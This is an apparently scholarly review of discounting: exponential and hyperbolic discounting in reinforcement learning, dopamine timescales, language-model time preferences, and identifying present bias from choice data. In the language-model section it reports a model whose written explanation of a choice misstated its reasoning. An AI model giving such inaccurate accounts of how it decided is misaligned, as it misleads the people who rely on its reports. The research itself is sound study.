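Strack and Taubinsky also show that researchers can identify time inconsistency if they measure how much money each option is worth to a person, as well as which one the person prefers. In the gym example, the person values going at 0.1 more than skipping when asked on Sunday, and the average over the later days is also 0.1. A time-consistent person's later valuations should equal the earlier one on average, as long as money is worth the same to them on both dates. If the later valuations are lower on average, the person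 has changed their mind in a way that new information cannot explain.

### What would tell the accounts apart

No single account fits all the evidence. The complexity of the calculation explains much of the hyperbolic curve in choices about money, but not the preference for the present that remains. Unknown risks explain why trust matters, but not why people break their own plans. Present bias explains why people commit themselves in advance, but not why the preference for immediate payment that Keren and Roelofsma found nearly disappeared when payments became risky. A system that learns preferences can use these differences. If a user becomes more patient once a service has proved reliable, they were allowing for risk. If they become more patient when the options are easier to compare, they were struggling with the calculation. If they keep asking for help sticking to a plan they understand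 well, present bias is more likely, and the system then has to decide whether to follow the plan or what the user wants in the moment.

| Account | Reversal as the date approaches | Demand for commitment | Regret | More reliable rewards | Harder choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown hazard rate | None if the person learns from survival | None | Only over bad luck | More patience | No change |
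| Possible early arrival | Yes, and sensible if timing is uncertain | Only after repeated experience with fixed dates | Only when dates are fixed | More patience, but the urge to switch may remain | No change |
| Certainty of the present | Yes, when the immediate reward becomes certain | Yes, if the person foresees the reversal | Yes, judged by the earlier plan | Less bias if later rewards also seem certain | No change |
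| Noisy forecasts | Yes, as the nearer reward becomes clearer | None | Yes, in hindsight | No change | Less patience |
| Difficult calculation | None from the difficulty itself | None, except by error | Yes, once the person sees the error | No change | A more hyperbolic curve |
| Present bias | Yes, without any news | Yes, if the person foresees the bias | Yes, and sometimes foreseen | No change | No change |

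## Does reinforcement learning discount the future as people do?

Reinforcement learning agents almost always discount exponentially, so an agent that makes a plan will still prefer it when the time comes to act, whereas many people change their minds. The difference matters because researchers commonly use the same mathematics to build agents and to represent what people want. They adopted exponential discounting mainly for practical reasons, not because it describes human patience.

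### The Bellman equation

At each step, an agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing the action in each state. The standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

It can rarely add up this sum directly, because the future is long and can unfold in many ways. Instead it uses the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action in terms of the value of the next one:

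Q(s, a) = E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, E is the average over possible outcomes, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In the gym example, an agent with γ = 0.9 values exercising at −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, and then buying the membership at −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9. It buys the membership and exercises, without ever having to look more than one step ahead.

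Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into a learning rule. After each step, the agent adds the reward it has just received to γ times its estimate of the new state's value. It then moves its old estimate for the previous state part of the way towards this total. The gap between this total and the old estimate is the reward prediction error.

The shortcut works only if the weights shrink at a constant rate. At the current step, later rewards have the weights d(1), d(2), d(3) and so on. At the next step, the same rewards have the weights d(0), d(1), d(2) and so on. Multiplying the second list by a single number gives the first only if the ratios d(1)/d(0), d(2)/d(1) and so on are all equal, which is the condition Strotz found for stable plans. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the ratios are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In the gym example, exercising is worth −1 at the door. The shortcut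 halves that and subtracts the price, giving −1.5 for the whole plan, but the plan's value at the start is 1.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that an agent that applies a hyperbolic rule one step at a time ends up discounting exponentially. They simulated a ten-step wait both as a single state and as a chain of ten states. With k = 1, a reward after the single state has a weight of 1/11, or 0.09. In the chain, the agent halves the value at each of the ten steps, which is exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 and gives a weight of about 0.001.

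### Why engineers discount at all

One reason to discount is that the task may end. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the chance that an episode continues for another step in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). An agent that doesn't discount but has a 1 percent chance of dying at every step assigns every policy the same value as an agent in a safe world with γ = 0.99. That 1 percent chance corresponds to the known hazard rate in Sozou's model.

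Discounting also keeps total reward finite. If one policy earns 1 at every step forever and another earns 2, both totals are infinite without discounting. With γ = 0.99, they are 100 and 200. Hyperbolic weights don't keep the totals finite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Fedus and colleagues therefore consider only tasks that end.

The third reason is that an agent estimating how its world works from limited data can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the true one, as Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. A planner picks whatever looks best in its estimated model, so it favours options whose value the model overestimates, and small errors compound over a long plan.

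Suppose an agent can take 10 now or walk 20 steps to collect 30, with a 10 percent risk of losing the prize at each step. The walk is worth 3.6 on average. If the agent has tried ten steps and lost nothing, which happens about a third of the time, it may conclude there is no risk and, without discounting, value the walk at 30. With a discount factor of γ = 0.94, it would value the walk at 8.7 and correctly take the 10. Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit of a shorter horizon as a limit on complexity, like a statistician's decision to fit a simpler curve to a small sample. If the agent's model is exact, a shorter horizon has no such benefit and can lead to worse plans.

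### Whether γ is part of the task

An engineer who lowers γ to make training more stable may also change which behaviour is best. In the gym example, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16γ + 30γ², which is positive only if γ is above about 0.59. The best policy is therefore to join and exercise when γ is 0.9, but to stay away when it is 0.5.

If γ helps to define the task, it should reflect somebody's preferences. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that nobody has shown that a fixed γ can do this in general. In his example, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff, and can jump down a level but never climb back. Walking the low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. He also assigns values to four routes that involve jumping down. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and those four routes imply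 values of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one. This ranks the best path last, and no other γ corrects the order.

Pitis then sets out seven axioms for rational planning. One of them, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank its plans the same way before and after taking the first action, so the axioms still rule out the naive gym member. Unlike the standard discount factor, the one that results can depend on the state and the action, and can even exceed 1 in places, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. More recently, *AdaGamma* (2026) proposes a discount factor that depends on the state, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general discount functions with sensitivity to risk.

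Pitis also proves that a fixed γ can give the best policy its correct value, though it may give other policies incorrect values. This result is of little help in learning preferences, because the people a system observes seldom follow the best policy.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, object to discounting for agents that run indefinitely in worlds too large to learn state by state. Such an agent has to generalise, so improving its behaviour in one state can make it worse in another, and comparing policies requires deciding how much each state counts. If each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it, a policy that earns r̄ per step on average has a value of r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ). Changing γ multiplies every policy's value by the same factor, so it does not change their ranking, although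 it still affects how the agent learns. Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising average reward.

### A hyperbolic agent made of exponential parts

Fedus and colleagues found a way to discount hyperbolically while keeping the Bellman equation. Their method starts from the identity

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt).

With k = 1, the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+t) is the average of γ^t over all values of γ between 0 and 1. So if the agent follows the same policy throughout, the hyperbolic value of an action is the average of its exponential values. Each exponential value obeys its own Bellman equation, so the agent can learn them all in the ordinary way and then average them.

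An agent can't learn a separate value function for each of infinitely many values of γ, so Fedus and colleagues use a finite set. Even five evenly spaced values of γ (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) come close to hyperbolic discounting at short delays, but they discount rewards too heavily at long ones.

| Delay | Average of five exponential weights | Hyperbolic weight (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
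| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Fedus and colleagues therefore use more values of γ near 1, but stop short of 1 because learning becomes unstable there. A single neural network processes the state, and a small separate output for each γ estimates the values under that γ. The same method can produce other discount functions by giving some values of γ more weight than others.

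They first tested the method in a simple world where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path number i takes i² steps and has a reward of i at the end. The agent faces a constant risk of dying during each episode, but the risk varies between episodes and the agent can't observe it. When its discounting parameter k matched the real distribution of risks, the hyperbolic agent estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best exponential agent. When the risks came from a uniform distribution instead, the advantage shrank, with errors of 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for the exponential one.

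They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari video games. The hyperbolic version did better than Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. But a version that learned values for many γs and acted on only one of them did nearly as well. Learning over several horizons seems to have helped the network represent the game better, and acting hyperbolically added little. Atari games are stable and repetitive, so they contain little of the unknown risk that would make hyperbolic discounting useful.

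Fedus and colleagues do not say whether their agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. It isn't resolute, because it recalculates its values at every step and isn't bound by an earlier plan. Whether it is naive depends on what the exponential estimates assume about later actions. In ordinary Q-learning, each estimate assumes the agent will later do whatever is best under that estimate's own γ.

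In the gym example, this produces a naive agent. The estimates with γ above 0.53 assume that the agent will exercise, and the rest assume that it will go home. Their average value for buying is 1.76, which is higher than the 1 that the full plan is worth. The agent buys, but at the door the average value of exercising is −1, so it goes home. If all the estimates correctly assumed that it will go home, buying would be worth −1 and the agent would refuse, as a sophisticated agent does. The averaging identity is compatible with both naive and sophisticated agents.

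### Several timescales in the brain

Kurth-Nelson and Redish had already used the averaging idea to explain how animals could discount hyperbolically. Their simulated animal consisted of many small agents, each with its own γ between 0 and 1, which voted on what to do. When the animal chose between two levers with different rewards and delays, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve. Over a chain of ten states, it still discounted hyperbolically if each small agent kept its own value estimates, but exponentially if the agents shared one set. Including more agents with a low γ made the animal more impatient, which Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest might help explain the steep discounting of smokers and problem gamblers.

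Neuroscientists have since found some of the diversity that this model assumes. The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the reward prediction error in temporal-difference learning. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded these neurons in mice that had learned to associate four odours with water arriving after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew.

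Across the 50 neurons analysed, exponential curves fitted individual responses better than hyperbolic ones. The discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation above the average would give a reward 3.75 seconds away a weight of 0.38, and one that far below would give it 0.02. For 43 neurons that the researchers also recorded while mice moved along a virtual track, the discount factors in the two tasks were correlated (r = 0.45), so the differences between neurons were not just noise. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats also have different time horizons in different parts of the striatum, a region involved in learning and action.

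These findings make it plausible that hyperbolic preferences come from combining exponential parts, but they don't show that the brain makes choices this way. Masset and colleagues used the mice's licking before the water arrived to measure how the animals discounted, and found no correlation with how their neurons discounted. The delays were only seconds long, and the odour task didn't let the mice choose between rewards. Researchers had earlier concluded that single neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues attribute that result to the earlier study's use of unexpected rewards as the zero-delay case, which probably exaggerated the response to immediate rewards.

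### Discounting in language models

Researchers have to infer a language model's time preferences from its answers, as they do with people, because no engineer set a γ for its choices between money now and money later. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a 27-question form on which people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They estimated a k below 0.005 for language models and about 0.013 for a human comparison group. If k is measured per day, $100 in 30 days is worth about $87 or more today to the models and about $72 to the people.

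This patience was not stable. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, a small model became more present-biased and a larger one more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, 960 prompts that offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month payment could meet. The model still chose the ten-year payment about half the time, and its choice depended on an option's position in the list, not the size of the reward. Among 30 models, only commercial frontier systems chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases, and the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

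The researchers then looked for the preference inside Qwen3. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity, and copied activity from one prompt into another to see what changed the answer. The methods converged on layers 17 to 35, about half of the network, with a strong effect in the attention part of layer 24. Time horizons there formed groups ordered from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, this ordering collapsed into a binary preference for sooner or later. The model therefore represented deadlines in detail but often failed to use them.

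Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also shift the preference by adding a fixed pattern to the activity in layer 22. This multiplied the odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, although adding more of the pattern made the model's writing worse. They call the evidence for this kind of control suggestive, and it comes from one small model.

Other studies raise doubts about whether a single k describes language models. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one, of roughly $25 to $85, later. A consistent discounter should wait more often as the extra money for waiting increases and less often as the delay grows. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern. Fitting a discount rate to choices like these is still possible, but the rate won't predict the model's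 later choices.

A model's explanation of its choice may not help either. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a shrinking amount in one week. The model took the earlier payment down to 17 cents and switched to the later one at 16. Its explanation said that the 16 cents would come one week earlier, when the difference was three weeks. The explanation also linked the switch to hyperbolic discounting, but a single list with two dates can't show that, because an exponential discount factor of 0.93 to 0.95 per week fits the switch equally well. The explanation looks more like a summary of what people tend to do than a report of how the model chose.

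### Patience and feedback

A discount factor γ that works well for an agent is weak evidence of how patient its user is, partly because the meaning of γ depends on how long a step lasts. With γ = 0.99 and steps of one second, a reward a minute away has a weight of 0.55, and a reward an hour away has practically none. With steps of one day, a reward a month away still has a weight of 0.74. An engineer who uses the same γ to model the user accidentally sets how impatient the user is, and also assumes that the user never abandons a plan merely because time has passed.

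A high γ also doesn't make an agent far-sighted if its feedback covers only the short run. Suppose an assistant suggests going to the gym, where the effort is worth −16 and the later benefit is worth 30. The user rates the suggestion during the workout. If the rating reflects only the effort, it is −16, and no γ can account for a benefit that nobody recorded. If the user also considers the benefit but gives it half weight because it is one step away, the rating is −16 + 15 = −1. The data then already contain the user's present bias, and an agent with γ close to 1 would maximise the long-run sum of present-biased ratings. In both cases, the agent would learn to stop suggesting exercise. To learn that the whole visit is worth −16 + 30 = 14, it would need feedback from after the benefit had arrived.

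## Can values and discounting both be recovered from observed choices?

Suppose a person can do tedious paperwork today to save time tomorrow. The paperwork has disutility c and the saved time has value b, so they do it if βδb is greater than c. If they refuse when c is 25, a preference learner can infer only that βδb is at most 25. The saved time may be worth little to them, or they may give little weight to anything that isn't immediate.

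Suppose varying the cost shows that the person accepts any cost up to 21, so that βδb = 21. Even if δ is 1, this fits someone who values the benefit at 21 and has no present bias, someone who values it at 30 and has β = 0.7, and someone who values it at 42 and has β = 0.5. No number of further choices of this kind would distinguish them. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value, so here βδb is identified but β, δ and b are not.

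If the learner asks one period ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β multiplies both. Agreeing is worth −βδc + βδ²b, which is positive whenever δb is greater than c. If the person agrees in advance to any cost up to 30, then δb = 30. Dividing the on-the-spot limit of 21 by this limit gives β = 21/30 = 0.7, and the learner doesn't need to know δ or b. It can find those too, by asking in advance about the same benefit arriving one period later. If the limit for that is 27, then δ = 27/30 = 0.9 and b = 30/0.9 ≈ 33.3.

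The advance choice has to be binding. If the person only predicts what they will do, a limit of 24 means they expect their β to be 0.8 when the time comes, which shows how naive they are but not how biased. Their tastes and information also have to stay the same between the two choices. Strack and Taubinsky showed that news arriving between them can push the ratio below 1 without any present bias.

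Most records of behaviour contain only spot choices, such as purchases, clicks and gym visits, so economists have tried to recover values and discounting from long sequences of them.

### Why almost any discounting fits

Economists usually start from a dynamic discrete choice model, the econometric counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. A person in some state, such as being fit or unfit, picks an action that affects the next state. The person also knows things the researcher can't see, such as their mood that day, which the researcher treats as random shocks from a known distribution. With the usual distribution, choices follow Boltzmann rationality, and the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their values.

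Suppose someone decides today whether to go to the gym, and tomorrow is the last day. Going raises their chance of being fit tomorrow by 50 percentage points, and being fit is worth 4, so a visit adds 2 to the expected value of tomorrow. A researcher can infer the 4 from choices on the last day, when there is no future to consider, but only after fixing the payoff of one action in every state, usually at zero. The person goes half the time, so the two actions are equally good on average. If u is the immediate payoff from going, then u + 2βδ = 0. This equation holds for someone with βδ = 0.9 and u = −1.8, and also for someone with βδ = 0.1 and u = −0.2, who dislikes going less but gives tomorrow less weight.

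A longer record of choices doesn't reveal both payoffs and discount factors. Each additional choice probability gives one more equation but also adds one more unknown payoff, so there are never enough equations to determine the discount factors too. John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) proved this for exponential discounting. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) extended the proof to sophisticated present-biased people in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. For any β and δ, exactly one set of payoffs reproduces the observed choices.

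A good fit is therefore no evidence that a learner has assumed the right discounting. The exponential learner in the gym example at the start failed to explain the naive member's choices only because the costs were fixed in advance. If it could also estimate the cost of buying a membership, it could explain those choices by inferring that the person enjoys buying memberships.

### Changing the future but not the present

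An exclusion restriction is an assumption that some variable affects a person's future but not their payoff today. If two people face the same payoff today but different futures, any difference in their choices must come from how much they care about the future.

Suppose a second group of people dislike going to the gym as much as the first, but a visit raises their chance of being fit by only 25 percentage points. For them, a visit adds 1 to the value of tomorrow instead of 2, and they go 35 percent of the time. The log odds of going are 0 for the first group and −0.62 for the second. The groups differ only in the value a visit adds to tomorrow, and a difference of 1 in that value changes the log odds by 0.62, so βδ = 0.62. Since the first group's log odds are 0, their dislike of going must equal the discounted benefit, which is 2 × 0.62 = 1.24.

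This estimate depends on the assumption that both groups dislike going equally, but people who get less out of exercise may also find it more unpleasant. If they dislike going by 0.3 more than the other group, the same attendance figures imply that βδ is 0.32.

Abbring and colleagues use margarine as an example. The price of a rival brand doesn't change how much a shopper enjoys the brand they buy today. But if shoppers become loyal to whatever they bought last, and today's prices help predict later ones, the rival's price affects how attractive it is to become loyal. An earlier study by Daljord and others used this restriction on current enjoyment, with exponential discounting, to estimate a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which gives a reward a month away about 3 percent of the weight of an immediate one.

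Such a low number could also come from present bias, because two periods of data identify only the product βδ. Separating the two factors takes at least three periods. A payoff two periods away that no later choice can affect has a weight of βδ², and dividing this by βδ, the weight on a payoff one period away, gives δ. If the two weights are 0.56 and 0.62, then δ is 0.90 and β is 0.69. Small measurement errors change these estimates a lot. If a researcher measures the 0.56 as 0.60, δ becomes 0.97 and β becomes 0.64. If they measure it as 0.50, δ becomes 0.81 and β becomes 0.77.

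### The dispute over present-biased models

In most real settings, later choices affect later payoffs, so the calculation also depends on what people expect to do in the future. Hanming Fang and Yang Wang (2015) claimed to have identified β, δ and the degree of naivety in such a model using exclusion restrictions, and applied it to women's decisions about mammograms. Abbring and Daljord replied in 2020 that the paper's main claim has no implications for whether the parameters are identified, and that its proof is incorrect and incomplete.

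Abbring and colleagues later found that exclusion restrictions usually identify β and δ if people are sophisticated, and they think Fang and Wang's own model may be identified too, despite the faulty proof. Each restriction gives a polynomial equation in β and δ, with coefficients determined by the data. Two restrictions give two equations, which normally have a limited number of solutions. A simple three-period example has only one, but with ten periods and both restrictions in the first, there could be as many as 81. If there is no solution, the model is inconsistent with the data.

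The method relies on sophistication because the researcher can infer a sophisticated person's expectations from their later choices, but can't infer a naive person's expectations that way.

Even where β and δ are identified, estimating them is difficult. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people making choices over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. With the exact choice probabilities, they recovered both numbers. With 100 simulated samples, the estimates spread along the curve βδ = 0.4, so the samples fixed the product fairly well but gave little information about either factor. When the researchers fitted an exponential model to data from the same people, they got a discount factor of 0.40.

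The two factors are hard to separate because they enter the equations in almost the same way, and in the three-period case only one term distinguishes them. Abbring and colleagues conclude that exclusion restrictions don't capture preference reversals well, although reversals are the defining feature of present bias. They report the same difficulty with the margarine data, but withhold those estimates because they no longer have access to the data. They suggest basing estimates more directly on reversals, as experiments do, or on people's willingness to restrict their own later choices.

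Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gets a single solution by assuming more. In his model, people are sophisticated, the horizon is finite and each action's average payoff in a given state never changes. If tastes are constant, a change in behaviour as the end approaches must come from having fewer periods left. The researcher must also know enough pairs of actions or states with equal payoffs, and must observe at least 3J − 1 periods, where J is the number of states. A model with five states needs at least 14 periods.

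Tsubota's simulations show how much data this can take. He used five states, 16 periods, δ = 0.9 and β = 0.85.

| People in the sample | Average estimate of δ (standard error) | Average estimate of β (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.82 (0.29) | 0.80 (0.30) |
| 10,000 | 0.89 (0.15) | 0.83 (0.20) |

Tsubota describes the performance as good, and the average estimates approach the true values as the sample grows. But even with 160,000 choices by people who all share the same preferences, an estimate of 0.83 for the present-bias parameter would be less than one standard error from 1. The payoffs were much easier to estimate. If the same holds outside simulations, a learner could know fairly precisely, given the model, how much someone dislikes an activity without knowing whether they are present-biased.

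### What a rush before the deadline shows

Heidhues and Strack (2021) show in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* that completion times alone cannot establish that people are present-biased. People often leave tasks until just before a deadline, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of present bias. Brown and Previtero (2018), for example, classified people who chose their health plan close to the deadline as procrastinators.

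The reason is that waiting can make sense when the cost of a task varies from day to day. Suppose a task must be done today or tomorrow, and δ is 1. Consider two people:

- Ana has no present bias. The task costs her 3 on four days out of five and 1 on the fifth, so tomorrow's expected cost is 2.6. She does the task today only if it costs 1.
- Ben has β = 0.5. His cost is equally likely to be anything between 1 and 11, so tomorrow's expected cost is 6, which counts as 3 today. He does the task today only if it costs less than 3.

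Ana and Ben each have a 20 percent chance of doing the task today and otherwise do it tomorrow. When they delay, Ana is waiting for an easier day and Ben is often procrastinating, but their completion times have the same distribution.

Heidhues and Strack prove that completion times for a task with a deadline contain no information about β or δ unless the researcher knows something about the payoffs. In their model, the payoff from doing the task comes from the same distribution in every period, and the researcher knows the exact probability that the person finishes on each day. Whatever the person's β and δ, the probability that they finish on a given day, if they haven't already, never falls as the deadline approaches. Conversely, any pattern of this kind fits any β and δ for some distribution of payoffs, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

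In one example, two people have 30 days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias, and the other has β = 0.8 and costs that are typically lower but more variable. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day, and each has a just over 73 percent chance of paying on the last day if they haven't already paid.

Researchers usually get an estimate by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack show how much the estimate depends on this assumption. In their example, a person with no present bias has five days to finish a task, and the payoffs come from a uniform distribution. The researcher knows the mean and spread of the payoffs and knows that δ is 1, but assumes the wrong shape.

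| Shape the researcher assumes | Estimated β, if the person is sophisticated (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.57 |

The normal distribution fits the completion times almost perfectly, so the researcher would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The extreme value distribution, which gives the worst estimate here, is the usual choice in dynamic discrete choice models. In a variant where the person is naive and the true β is 0.9, the estimates move further from the truth as the researcher observes more periods.

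The positive results on exclusion restrictions also assume that the researcher knows the shock distribution. Heidhues and Strack's proof covers only tasks that people complete once, so it doesn't overturn those results. It is still a good reason to try several distributions before trusting an estimate of β.

It would help to ask people at the end of each day what they would pay for someone else to take over the unfinished task. If a person is waiting for an easier day, the value of waiting should fall quickly as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances remain. If they are waiting because of present bias, it can fall slowly. But this method requires a lot of data. In the uniform example, five days of answers are consistent with any β between 0.82 and 1.28, even if the researcher knows that δ is 1. Twenty days of answers narrow β to a small range if the researcher knows δ, but otherwise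 a β of 0.84 still fits.

In the model, when payoffs come from the same distribution every day, nobody wants to commit to an earlier deadline, not even a sophisticated person with a strong present bias, because a later deadline gives them more chances of an easy day.

### Mosquito nets and beliefs about malaria

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, collected data on beliefs as well as choices. They studied households in rural Odisha, India, that could buy insecticide-treated mosquito nets on credit and later pay for the retreatment that keeps the nets effective. Nearly half of the households bought no nets, although people in the area reported that malaria was costly and that nets worked well.

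The researchers asked each household how likely malaria was with and without a treated net, and how its income might change. These beliefs serve as the exclusion restriction. A household that expects more protection from a net has more to gain later but pays the same price today. The restriction would fail if worrying about malaria made people unhappy now, or if households that didn't want nets convinced themselves that malaria was unlikely.

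Households also answered survey questions about their time preferences. The researchers assumed that the answers were related to a household's type (time-consistent, naive or sophisticated), without necessarily revealing it, and had no other connection with its choices. If the mix of types varies with the answers but each type's behavior doesn't, the researchers can work out the share of each type and how it chooses. They cannot tell which type any particular household is.

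Whether the data identify both β (present bias) and δ (the long-run discount factor) depends on whether households are time-consistent, sophisticated or naive. For all three types, choices in the last two periods identify the product βδ. Time-consistent households have β = 1, so this product equals δ. For sophisticated households, first-period choices identify β and δ separately. For naive households, the data give only a range of possible values, because their early choices depend on how they wrongly expect to behave later. If households foresee only part of their bias, β and the β they expect to have can be identified only if δ is already known.

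Mahajan and colleagues avoided this problem in their estimates by assuming that all types share the same δ. The choices of time-consistent households then identify δ for everyone, and dividing βδ by δ gives β for the rest. This may be why the researchers recovered the parameters well in simulations with samples like theirs, although they suggest that the data on beliefs also helped.

| Type | Share of households | Estimated β |
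|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | About one-third | 1 (by definition) |
| Naive | About one-half | 0.06 |
| Sophisticated | About one-sixth | 0.16 |

These values of β are far below those from experiments. With a β of 0.06, a household would turn down a net unless the later benefit was at least about 17 times the cost. The model treats shocks as independent from one period to the next, so a lasting shortage of money that the researchers didn't observe could look like present bias. The estimated bias also depends on assumptions about tastes, and it became even stronger when the researchers assumed that all types had the same payoffs.

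The researchers also offered households a contract that bundled the net with two later re-treatments, with the re-treatments paid for in advance. Naive households were more likely to buy it. They may have expected to re-treat their nets anyway and seen little harm in paying early. Using the contract to identify sophisticated households would therefore have labelled many naive ones sophisticated.

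### What each kind of data can identify

An ordinary log of purchases or visits contains only spot choices, so a system that learns from it needs assumptions to separate values from discounting. Collecting advance choices would often be a better use of effort than collecting more spot choices. A food-delivery app could ask some users on Sunday to choose Friday's lunch, ask them again on Friday, and carry out one of the two choices at random.

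| Data | What they identify | What the researcher must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Spot choices | The product βδb; with an exclusion restriction and three or more periods, usually β and δ separately, but imprecisely | The distribution of shocks is known, something changes the future but not today's payoff, and people are sophisticated |
| Advance choices compared with spot choices | β, and also δ if the delay before the benefit varies | Advance choices are binding, and tastes and information don't change |
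| Forecasts of one's own behaviour, compared with advance choices | The believed β | Forecasts are honest, and tastes and information don't change |
| Completion times | Nothing about β or δ | Payoffs come from the same unknown distribution every day; assuming a shape gives an estimate, but one that depends on the shape |
| Completion times and the value of an unfinished task | A range for β and δ, which narrows with many periods | The same as for completion times, and people value money consistently from day to day |
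| Beliefs about future events, with choices and survey answers | The share of each type, β and δ for sophisticated people, and a range for naive people | Beliefs don't affect today's payoff, survey answers matter only as signs of type, and the distribution of shocks is known |
| Commitment purchases | That the person expects to be time-inconsistent, but not the size of β | The person gives something up for the restriction, gets nothing else from it and understands the offer |

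## How do inverse reinforcement learning methods handle time-inconsistent people?

Economists have mostly tried to separate values from discounting by finding better data. Inverse reinforcement learning researchers have worked more on the behavioural model, replacing the assumption that people choose almost optimally with models that allow for temptation.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that both fields still usually assume Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people mostly make good choices but with random errors. Suppose someone sets out each day for lunch at a vegetarian café, which is worth 5 on arrival and another 5 a step later, for a total of 10. There is a donut shop on the way, where a donut is worth 8 at once and −6 a step later, for a total of 2. They go into the donut shop on seven days out of ten.

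If someone chooses a donut over lunch seven times out of ten, a Boltzmann learner with a noise scale of 1 infers that the donut is worth 0.85 more to them than the lunch (the natural logarithm of 7/3), when it is really worth 8 less. The model assumes that people choose the better of two options more than half the time, so the learner concludes that the option they choose more often is better. Another year of records showing the same pattern would make the learner more certain of this wrong conclusion.

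### Building temptation into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, kept the random errors but changed how the person values the future. In their model, a person in state s values action a at

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

U(s, a) is the undiscounted value of the action, a′ is the action the person expects to take in the next state s′, and E is again the average over possible outcomes. The delay d is the number of steps ahead the person is looking, so it is 0 for the action they are about to take and rises by 1 with each step they imagine. The odds of each action depend on these values and a noise parameter, as in the Boltzmann model.

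Naive and sophisticated people differ only in the delay they use to predict their later choice, a′. A naive person uses d + 1, as if their later self would weigh things as they do now. A sophisticated person uses 0, because the choice will be immediate when they make it. Both use 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated person predicts their own choices correctly.

Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two walkers, Alice and Beth. Their map has a second donut shop, identical to the first but slightly closer to the starting point and in another direction. There is also a longer route to the café that avoids both shops. With the values above and k = 1, the options look like this from the start:

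| Option | Steps away | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Closer donut shop | 2 | 1.17 |
| Donut shop on the way to the café | 3 | 0.80 |
| Café by the short route | 5 | 1.55 |
| Café by the long route | 6 | 1.34 |

Alice is naive. To predict what she will do at the door of the donut shop on the way, she uses a delay of 3, which makes the donut worth 0.80 and the café 1.55, so she expects to walk past. When she gets there, the donut is worth 5 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 2.92, so she goes into the donut shop. Beth is sophisticated. She uses a delay of 0 for the same prediction, compares 5 with 2.92, and foresees that she would go in, so she takes the long route.

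Evans and colleagues infer preferences by working backward from the walker's path. They estimate everything unknown about the walker: the value of each option, the walker's beliefs, k, the noise parameter, and the type (consistent, naive or sophisticated). For each combination of these, a program calculates how likely the observed path would be and multiplies that by the combination's prior probability. The results show how probable each combination is relative to the others, given the path.

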